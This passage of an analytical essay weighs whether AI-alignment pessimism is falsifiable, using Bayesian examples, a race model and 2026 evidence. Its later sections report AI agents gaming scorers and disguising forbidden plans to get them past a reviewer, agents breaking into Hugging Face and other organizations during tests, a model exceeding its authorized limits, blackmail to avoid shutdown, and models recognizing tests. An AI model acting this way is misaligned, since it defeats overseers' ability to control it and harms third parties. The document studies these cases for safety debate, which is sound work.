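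Critics should face the same test. Another commenter in that discussion complained that when researchers demonstrate dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it because the researchers provoked it or the setting was artificial. That may be a fair criticism of a particular experiment, but someone who demands evidence from existing systems should say beforehand what laboratory results they would accept. Barnett and colleagues predict, in effect, that repeated adjustment will keep making AIs more controllable as they become more powerful. If control got worse and they replied that companies hadn't made enough adjustments yet, they would need to say how many would be enough.

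### Moving between claims without saying so

Each of the three pessimistic claims, taken separately, can be made testable. A success that lasted for a stated period would contradict the structural claim for that period. The method-bound claim rules out success with a class of methods, provided that people define the class. The timeline claim is vague until its holder adds a date and a probability, but people can then begin to check it well before superintelligence. The charge that pessimism is unfalsifiable is therefore too broad if it means that no possible event could show a pessimist to be wrong.

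Someone who moves between the two claims can avoid most of the risk of being refuted that comes with making either one alone. Suppose a speaker says that current techniques can't align a superintelligence. Researchers then use them to align a series of increasingly capable systems, and the speaker replies that there still won't be enough time. Later, AI progress slows and there seem to be decades left. The speaker now says that time was never the problem, because current techniques can't work. Each reply might be reasonable on its own, but together they let the speaker concede nothing, even though each result counted against one of the speaker's claims.

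Asserting all three claims amounts to asserting the structural claim, since that claim implies the other two. Asserting that at least one of the three is true commits a person only to the much weaker claim that current techniques won't work or that a working method will probably come too late. The motte-and-bailey is effective because a speaker who moves between the claims without saying so sounds as if they were asserting the structural claim, but has to defend only the weaker one.

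Even the weaker statement can be falsified in principle. If people built a superintelligence with today's techniques and lived safely with it, that would refute all three claims. But that test would come after the decision the debate is supposed to inform. Before then, a speaker who moves freely between the claims can explain away each partial result, so "functionally unfalsifiable" describes this way of arguing better than it describes any of the claims.

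Popper described something similar in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He thought that Marx's theory of history originally made testable predictions, some of which failed. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which saved the theory but made it impossible to refute. Finding out whether pessimists have done the same requires comparing dated statements, and Barnett and colleagues allege a long-standing pattern without quoting any earlier statement alongside a later reinterpretation.

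In the comment mentioned above, Yudkowsky describes two occasions when he openly changed MIRI's mission. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who had given money to push ahead with building AI, that alignment might need attention. In the early 2020s he announced that MIRI would turn from technical workshops to warning the public. Both cases count against the idea that he hides his revisions, but they are changes of strategy, and a person can announce those while staying vague about what would refute the underlying claim.

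Optimists can protect themselves in the same way. An optimist might say that today's methods will be enough and then, after a serious failure, say only that some method must exist. No experiment could refute the second claim, so confidence in today's methods shouldn't carry over to it. If the optimist returns to the first claim once the failure is forgotten, a critic can fairly ask what has changed.

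## How changing the claim changes the weight of evidence

A pessimist who switches from one claim to another may remain just as sure that alignment will fail. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how strongly each claim predicted the evidence that made them switch. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can be used to calculate how much their confidence should change.

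### Bayes' rule

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability a person gives H before seeing E. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability that E would occur if H were true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability they should give H afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(E) is the average probability of the evidence under all the competing hypotheses, weighted by their priors. A hypothesis therefore becomes more probable if it gave the evidence a higher probability than this average, and less probable if it gave a lower one.

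The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with American deaths in 2000. About 0.87 per cent of the population died that year. People aged 75 or over made up 57 per cent of those who died and about 6 per cent of the population, so the chance that a randomly chosen person of that age died is 0.0087 × 0.57 / 0.060, or about 8 per cent. People often confuse the likelihood (57 per cent) with the posterior (8 per cent).

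Doctors can look up how often a medical test is right, so they can agree on the likelihoods even if they disagree about whether a patient is ill. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so the likelihoods in the alignment debate are judgements too, and people can easily adjust them after seeing the result.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and aren't estimates of anything. The three pessimistic claims also overlap, since the structural claim implies the other two, so the example treats them as separate causes of failure:

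- Structural: no method can work.
- Method-bound: current methods can't work, and nobody finds another one in time.
- Timeline: a current method could work, but people don't get it working in time.

The remaining possibility is that people solve alignment in time, by any method. Suppose researchers use a current method to quickly remove several known failures from existing AI models.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of this success | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
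|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Method-bound | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Timeline | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Solved in time | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The likelihoods in the first two rows are low but not zero, because a method that would fail with a superintelligence might still fix visible faults in weaker systems. Under the timeline hypothesis, current methods work, but slowly, so a quick success would be mildly surprising.

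The total probability of failure falls from 0.70 to 0.53. Most of the drop comes from the method-bound claim. The timeline claim hardly changes, because its likelihood of 0.5 is almost the same as the average of 0.51. The result was equally likely under the method-bound and structural claims, so the experiment can't help anyone choose between them, and the method-bound claim remains three times as probable as the structural one.

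Now suppose a speaker accepts that the result counts against the first two claims, but shifts to saying that there was never going to be enough time anyway, and stays at 0.70. The probabilities of the first two claims now add up to 0.24, so the speaker must be giving the timeline claim about 0.46. The evidence supports 0.29, and nothing in the experiment justifies the difference.

Total pessimism would fall from 0.70 to 0.64 even if the speaker replied that the timeline claim had predicted this success all along and gave it a likelihood of 1. To keep total pessimism at 0.70 with the other likelihoods unchanged, the timeline claim's likelihood would have to be about 1.47, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

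Another check is to ask what the speaker would have said if the experiment had failed. The likelihoods of a failure are 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, so a failure would have raised total pessimism to 0.88. The prior has to equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is, a law the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "mixing". Here 0.51 × 0.53 + 0.49 × 0.88 gives 0.70. A speaker who stays at 0.70 after a success but would have gone up to 0.88 after a failure has an average of 0.79, above the prior of 0.70, which means they expected beforehand that the experiment would make them more pessimistic.

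A pessimist can consistently stay close to 0.70 by holding that the experiment reveals little. Yudkowsky and Soares could repeat their point that training makes models look good whatever their motives are. With likelihoods of 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, a success lowers pessimism only to 0.68, but a failure would raise it only to 0.76 instead of 0.88.

A small change of mind isn't a sign of drift either. Given the likelihoods in the table, someone who began with a 95 per cent probability of failure, divided among the three claims in the same proportions, should come down only to 90 per cent. They may look stubborn, but the probability they give to success has almost doubled.

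### A legitimate move to the timeline claim

Suppose we now learn that AI progress is unexpectedly fast, for example that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors. Let the probability of this news be 0.5 if either the structural or the method-bound claim is true, 0.9 if the timeline claim is true, and 0.4 if people will solve alignment in time. Updating the posteriors in the table gives probabilities of 0.05 for the structural claim, 0.15 for the method-bound claim, 0.46 for the timeline claim, and 0.33 for people solving alignment in time.

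The timeline claim now has a probability of 0.46, the same as the drifting speaker gave it, but this time a separate observation raised it. Total pessimism is 0.67. Without the alignment success, the same observation would have raised total pessimism from 0.70 to 0.80, so the speaker is still counting the success as evidence against pessimism.

This calculation assumes that, under each hypothesis, the alignment success doesn't change the probability of the news about AI progress. That could easily be wrong. If AI systems also did the alignment work, the two results have a common cause, and multiplying their likelihoods as if they were independent would count that cause twice. An optimist might also reject the figure of 0.4 and propose another, arguing that fast AI progress is to be expected if AI systems help to solve alignment.

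### A race between alignment and superintelligence

The timeline claim is about whether a working alignment method or superintelligence will arrive first. The simplest model gives each a constant yearly rate, a for the alignment method and c for superintelligence, and assumes that neither affects the other. In any short interval dt, the chance that the method arrives is a × dt and the chance that superintelligence arrives is c × dt. If one of them arrives in that interval, the chance that it is the alignment method is a/(a + c). Because the rates never change, this is also the overall chance that the alignment method arrives first.

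If a = 0.02 and c = 0.2, again for illustration, people would need on average 50 years to find an alignment method and 5 years to build a superintelligence. The probability that they find the method first is 0.02/0.22, or about 9 per cent.

A halt of h years before the race lets only alignment research continue. The chance that it finds nothing in that time is e^(−ah), and if it finds nothing the race begins as before. So the chance that alignment comes first is

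1 − e^(−ah) × c/(a + c)

| Situation | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|
| No halt | 9% |
| No halt, alignment research twice as fast | 17% |
| Ten-year halt | 26% |
| Ten-year halt, with alignment research at half speed until it ends | 18% |
| Ten-year halt, after which superintelligence approaches at twice the rate | 22% |
| Ten-year halt, alignment research twice as fast throughout | 44% |
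| Thirty-year halt | 50% |
| Any halt, if a = 0 | 0% |

The structural claim corresponds to a = 0, in which case no halt helps, however long. Under the other assumptions, a halt helps a good deal, especially when people also speed up alignment research. Even in the thirty-year case, alignment succeeds only half the time.

Changing who does the research could make a long halt more useful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. In the race model, a twenty-year halt gives alignment a 39 per cent chance of coming first. If better researchers increased *a*, the rate of solving alignment, fivefold after the first ten years, the chance would be 80 per cent.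 Someone who thinks today's researchers are getting nowhere can therefore still have good reason to want more time.

Even if alignment comes first, the method may fail on the first critical try. Let q be the chance that it works on that try. Assuming that an unaligned superintelligence means failure, the chance of success is q multiplied by the chance that alignment comes first. With q = 0.5, the 9 per cent chance without a halt becomes about 5 per cent, and the 26 per cent chance with a ten-year halt becomes 13 per cent.

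As a halt gets longer, the chance of having a method approaches certainty, but the chance of success cannot exceed q. This expresses Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try numerically. If people also used a ten-year halt to learn how to test methods on weaker systems, and this raised q from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of success would rise from 13 to 18 per cent.

A halt would also produce some evidence about the structural claim. Suppose someone gives that claim a probability of 0.1 and otherwise expects a to be 0.02. Ten years without a solution should raise that probability only to 0.12, because a decade of failure is quite likely even if the problem is solvable. A hundred years without a solution should raise it to 0.45.

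### What the race model leaves out

The model's constant rates imply that progress never accumulates. A field that has worked on alignment for thirty years has the same chance of solving it in the next year as one that began yesterday. Real research builds on earlier results, and it may also speed up sharply near the end, as in Greenblatt's estimate of how much alignment work AI systems might do.

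The two rates aren't independent either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers who race spend less time at each level of capability, so they make less progress on safety before reaching the next one. Competition also gives them a reason to move people and computing power away from safety research. If so, slowing down would help more than the formula suggests, because lowering c would also speed up alignment work.

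In the model, a halt is also perfectly safe, although dangerous systems might already be running when it starts. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating existing AI models from the danger of training stronger ones. A pause stops only the danger from training. Gan studies the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost all mental work, and assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan's model starts from a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during that period, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

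In this scenario, a pause of twelve months at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, reduces the risk to 15 per cent. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

- m, the protection that a month of safety research adds
- A, the danger that still lies ahead
- w, the monthly danger from the systems already running

A short pause reduces the total danger if m × A is larger than w. At the start of the period, with safety research at its usual share of computing power, m × A is about fifty times w. By the sixteenth month, w is larger because the systems in use have become dangerous and little future danger is left to prevent. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause at any time only prolongs the exposure.

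Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgements and points out that nobody has measured it. The fall from 75 to 15 per cent is therefore what follows if safety research is about as productive as those forecasters think, and is no evidence that a pause would work.

A single value of *a* also hides differences between developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause of 36 months between a leader and a follower. In its illustrative scenario, a 10.3 per cent chance of global catastrophe remains even if both comply. The follower, whose safety research is slower, accounts for 8.9 points of that. If the follower's safety research matches the leader's, the total falls to 1.5 per cent. An agreement that only stopped both sides from building stronger systems would miss most of this benefit.

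### What a call for a temporary halt assumes

Anyone who proposes a temporary halt as a way to solve alignment assumes that time helps, which in the race model means that *a* is above zero during the halt. They can't also hold that no method will ever work. Someone who accepts the structural claim may support a temporary halt for other reasons, such as gaining a few more years of life or a better chance of making the halt permanent. Cappelen and colleagues remark that even if every route to survival will fail, people should still prefer the disaster to come later.

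Bostrom finds that fairly slow progress in safety research justifies the longest delays in launching superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest calculation, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with a safe one, so launching it at once would lengthen the average life unless the risk of killing everyone were above 97 per cent. He then allows research to reduce the risk over time. If progress is very fast, people don't need to wait long, but if it is very slow, an early launch is usually better because waiting does little to reduce the risk while people keep dying of other causes.

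The exception is when the initial risk is very high and research can hardly reduce it. The best choice is then never to launch. So "alignment research is going nowhere" is an argument for a permanent ban if launching means almost certain death, but on Bostrom's assumptions it is an argument for going ahead if the risk is 50 per cent. Many people who want a halt would reject those assumptions because they leave out future generations. But the result shows how much a pessimist's recommendation can depend on which claim they are making and how sure they are of it.

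Drift can therefore distort a recommendation even when the overall forecast is nearly right. In the worked example, the evidence supports a probability of 0.29 that current methods would work if people had longer. The drifting speaker puts it at 0.46, and so overestimates the benefit of halting AI development while researchers keep using the same methods. In the method-bound cases, which have a further probability of 0.18, a halt would help only if researchers used it to look for different methods.

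The choice of claim even affects whether a safety success is good news. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technique that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a stronger AI defeats the technique in 2040 and destroys humanity. If a ban is humanity's only hope, preventing visible failures in weak systems could make survival less likely, because those failures would be the reason for a ban. On the timeline claim, the same technique might be a step towards a solution. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident avoids its harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

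### What a testable statement of pessimism must specify

Someone who wants others to be able to check their pessimism has to commit to five things beforehand:

1. The class of methods. "Anything like current techniques" needs a description of both the training procedure and how well developers understand the result, so that nobody has to decide after a success whether it counts.
2. A deadline. "In time" should be replaced by a year, together with how long people must survive afterwards before the attempt counts as a success.
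3. The number of retries. Predicting that a single attempt will fail is a much weaker claim than predicting that 25 in a row will.
4. A probability. "Very likely" lets the speaker claim to have been right whatever happens.
5. An observation that would lower the probability, with a date for it and the new figure.

For example, a pessimist might say that if anyone builds a superintelligence by gradient descent before 2045, while understanding neural networks no better than developers did in 2026, the first attempt has an 80 per cent chance of killing or disempowering most of humanity within ten years. They might add that they would lower this to 60 per cent if a particular experiment succeeded by the end of 2030. In this experiment, one team lists a model's failures, and another team, which hasn't seen the list, trains the model to stop a different set of failures. The experiment succeeds if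 most of the failures on the first team's list also disappear.

Under this statement, a successful experiment would lower the estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, which changes the odds of disaster from 4:1 to 1.5:1. The author must therefore think the experiment is about 2.7 times as likely to succeed if the first attempt at superintelligence would go well as if it would go badly. If they also give the experiment a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, they should raise their estimate to about 89 per cent if 2030 ends without a success. If the experiment does succeed and they stay at 80 per cent because time is short, readers can see that they are now defending a different claim and can ask what evidence they have for it.

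## What results from existing AI systems say about each claim

An August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), resembles the experiment imagined above, in which a team trains a model to stop certain failures and then checks whether failures on an unseen list disappear too. In this case, AI agents did the training instead of people. The study bears mainly on the method-bound claim, because the agents used ordinary training methods and had to show that their fixes carried over to new tests.

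### Automated researchers and known failures

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models. They worked on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised. The models they tried to fix were small, with about two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, the procedure was:

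1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each chose a method, described it in a short paper and, once an AI monitor had approved the code, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
3. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these tests but never saw the questions.
4. The agents posted their results on a shared forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

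The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result (b) and a perfect result (1) that training closed. This is (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the trained model's result. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on just one benchmark. They rejected methods that significantly weakened the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

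For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents knew nothing about. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They helped with almost every failure in Petri, a tool that tests whether a model misbehaves in simulated conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

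The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

The study is evidence against the view that today's training only hides a fault in the particular cases it covers. The agents succeeded with current techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98 per cent of their attempts were variations on one approach. With a broad set of tests, they produced a broad fix for one kind of failure, but when they worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

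The hidden benchmark also measured the same failure that the agents were trying to remove, which makes it an easier test than the imagined experiment. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can make another worse. They also list unknown or rare failures as a problem for automated research, because the agents have nothing to optimize without a benchmark.

A pessimist can easily accept all of this. Yudkowsky has always expected developers to learn from weak systems, and a model with a few billion parameters can't deceive its makers as part of a plan, so the result was fairly likely even if the method-bound claim is true. The result gives optimists better evidence about speed, because an agent cost about $4 an hour while the human researchers cost $150, and giving the agents a human's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

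In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached a Petri score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This setup is closer to what Greenblatt hopes for, in which each AI aligns a somewhat smarter successor. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten known failures.

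Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

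Anthropic published the study on its blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". It also says that the agents "largely" preserved the models' capabilities, while parts of the blog post omit that qualifier. The new wording fits the evidence better. Here optimists narrowed a claim in public, much as MIRI did when it revised *AGI Ruin*.

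### Frontier models that exceeded their limits

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of what its users had authorized. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the new model did not reliably stay within those limits.

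This counts in favour of the method-bound claim. OpenAI knew about the failure, had tests for it and had reported progress on it one version earlier, yet its methods didn't produce a successor it was willing to release. Optimists can reply that the tests caught the problem and the company held the model back, as a careful developer should. Both readings are fair, but neither shows whether more training of the same kind would solve the problem, so the shelving is weak evidence about whether current techniques can ever work.

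Earlier incidents are more troubling because companies discovered the problem only after their models had done something harmful. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

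Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. It also reports that biased reasoning has decreased over time across its released models.

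Yudkowsky and Soares expect bad behaviour to appear in unfamiliar conditions, so a model that passes its audits and then attacks a real organization clearly fits their theory. But the agents at Hugging Face seem to have been pursuing a good score, which Barnett and colleagues could call a familiar flaw in how companies set tasks. The incidents make it less likely that today's training and auditing are good enough. They don't show whether the models have alien drives, or whether a few more rounds of adjustment would remove the problem.

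The failed audits also weaken the encouraging result from Chen and colleagues, whose final test was an automated audit, Petri. A fix that passes Petri is real progress on what Petri measures, but the incidents show that an audit can miss serious problems.

### Capability has a measured speed, but alignment doesn't

A test of the timeline claim would ideally compare how fast capability and alignment are improving. Reasonable measures exist for capability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent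 of the time. At these rates, the lengths grow about 17-fold and 7-fold a year, respectively.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Sonnet 5 scores two points below the version of Opus 4.8 it tried to align, so at that pace the "successor" was about seven weeks ahead.

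Jan Leike of Anthropic regards automated auditing as the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May, and that Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

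| Measure | What it shows | Why it can't settle the race |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Task length doubled every 89 days from 2024 | Unreliable above 16 hours; says nothing about motives |
| Epoch's index | Best score rises about 14 points a year | Nobody knows which score corresponds to superintelligence |
| Anthropic's automated audits | Large improvement between May and November 2025 | Audits before release later missed severe misalignment |
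| Chen and colleagues' share of the gap closed | Improvement on ten known failures | Each score depends on the starting model and the chosen tests |
| OpenAI's tests for Astra | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits | Compares two models, using the developer's own new tests |

None of the alignment measures can be compared with the capability measures. Companies change their audits as they discover new failures, and models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Leike says Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much better at recognizing tests, and that the finished model was less aware of them and less misaligned. He thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the measured progress.

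Even a reliable rate of improvement in alignment wouldn't settle the timeline claim, because the standard rises as AI systems become more capable. A chatbot that breaks a rule once in a thousand conversations may be tolerable, but that error rate is not tolerable in an agent that can break into other companies. The timeline claim depends on how much work remains before people have a method good enough for superintelligence, which none of these measures shows.

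The evidence does strengthen one half of the timeline claim, that capability is advancing quickly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Chen and colleagues show that models that help build their successors can also speed up alignment research on problems with quick, cheap tests. They warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer. In that case, they expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

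Some company leaders now talk about the race in similar terms. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI paused some of its work, its chief executive Sam Altman recalled a promise to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI says it used a two-week pause in certain training to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. The pause lasted about a sixth of METR's doubling time, and OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August.

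Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for "an extra year or two". That month he also published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. His request implies that more time would help, but it isn't evidence that a year or two would be enough.

How much a halt would help depends on how fast alignment research is going. With the figures used earlier in the race model, a two-year halt raises the chance that alignment comes first from 9 to 13 per cent. If alignment takes five years on average instead of 50, the same halt raises that chance from 50 to 66 per cent. Anyone who expects a two-year halt to make a large difference must therefore already be fairly optimistic about the research.

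### Why the structural claim barely moves

All these results come from a few methods and from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. As in the worked example, successes with such systems are about as likely under the structural claim as under the claim that current methods can't work. Failures are also about as likely under either claim, because whether or not a working method exists, companies that haven't found one, or haven't used it properly, could release models that exceed their limits.

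Yampolskiy can fairly add the incidents to his list of complex software that went wrong, but they don't show that imperfect safety makes disaster certain, which is the step his argument is missing. Ellen and Landry's theory is about self-sustaining machines, and none of the systems discussed here is self-sustaining.

Automating the research doesn't test the structural claim either. Leike argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI researcher as good as a human could too. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether humans could. If no method exists, no number of AI researchers will find one, and only a long failure would be much evidence about whether one exists.

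Leike says that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight on hard "fuzzy" tasks, where nobody can easily check the answer, and made little progress. He doesn't know why. The record of failure is short so far, so it is mainly a reason to worry that alignment won't be solved in time.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Leike has been optimistic for years. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that his approach to aligning superintelligence was "pretty likely" to work. He became more nervous in early 2025. Companies were using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results, and the resulting models were cheating on tests and lying. He wrote an internal memo about this that he now says "didn't age well".

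Leike had feared that scaling up reinforcement learning would produce models that developers couldn't align, but he now thinks fairly simple changes to the training work well. For example, he says Anthropic's measured rate of "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmail to avoid a shutdown, has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. He wrote this months before the break-ins of 2026, which were a different kind of failure.

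He writes in his subtitle that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but he calls the problem of aligning a superintelligence unsolved. He expects many current approaches to stop working in the same way once people can't understand what a model is doing. His hope rests on the intermediate goal of building an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He also makes a version of the timeline claim, warning that automated research could speed up capabilities and leave people with little time.

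A commenter on Leike's essay objected that, under this plan, copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human scientists correct one another partly because they make different ones. The commenter also argued that judgement enters every step of the research, from writing code to choosing which results to plot, so nobody can isolate the risky part and check it. The agents nearly all chose the same method for sycophancy, which fits the worry about shared mistakes, though they did change approach on two other failures when something else worked better.

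Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, drew a gloomier conclusion from much of the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says researchers have hardly encountered the hard parts of alignment yet, because humans can still read what a model did and judge it, which he, like Aschenbrenner, expects to change.

Hubinger is unusually easy to check because he had given probabilities at the beginning of 2024 for three ways in which a model might acquire bad motives:

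| Source of the danger | His estimate in early 2024 that it would be catastrophic | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Already happens, but so far in forms that are easy to detect; no new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a company | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and researchers have barely met it; no new figure |

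He openly lowered one estimate, the smallest. This is an honest partial update, since the good behaviour of models trained on text is evidence about the first danger and much weaker evidence about the third. But if companies train models on long tasks for several years and the expected power-seeking doesn't appear, he should lower his estimate for the third as well.

Hubinger also places alignment on his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine through the Apollo programme to settling whether P equals NP. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he says it could come close. These judgements are about how much effort a solution would take, but he also worries about timelines, saying that there may not be time to leave everything to automated researchers at the end.

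Greenblatt puts even more weight on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. That can be true only if such an effort could produce methods that work.

Yudkowsky and Soares published their main recent statements before the 2026 results. MIRI's 2025 version of *AGI Ruin* uses slightly softer wording but doesn't explain the change, so readers can't tell whether better-behaved models had lowered Yudkowsky's estimate.

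### What forecasters said in 2023 would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find out in advance which observations would settle such disagreements. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

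The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent collapse. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

They also said how they would revise these estimates if certain things happened by 2030. The table gives median answers, and its probability column lists the worried group first and the sceptics second.

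| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Worried group's risk estimate if it does / doesn't | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
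| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

The question about METR did the most to narrow the expected gap between typical pairs from the two groups, but the effect was small. In the example that Rosenberg and colleagues work through, the gap shrank from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from the worried participants becoming less worried if nobody found these abilities by 2030. Near-term economic growth and many advances in capability would have changed hardly anyone's mind, so the trends that METR and Epoch measure are unlikely to change either group's views much.

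The answers are evidence against the general claim that AI pessimists can't say what would change their minds. The worried group named events that would cut its estimate to between 2 and 9 per cent, and two of those events wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's estimate at all. But the worried participants were much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, so the study can't show how people with estimates above 80 per cent would have answered.

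All these questions run until the end of the decade, so nobody can yet record a "no", and the events of 2026 don't clearly justify a "yes". METR's report on the Hugging Face attack describes agents breaking into a real company, but that doesn't show they can copy themselves and evade shutdown. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that is different from disabling a model because it sought power. OpenAI's pauses were voluntary and covered only one company. Leike's optimism doesn't count towards the question about researchers because he isn't one of the five it names (Christiano, Soares, Shah, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo).

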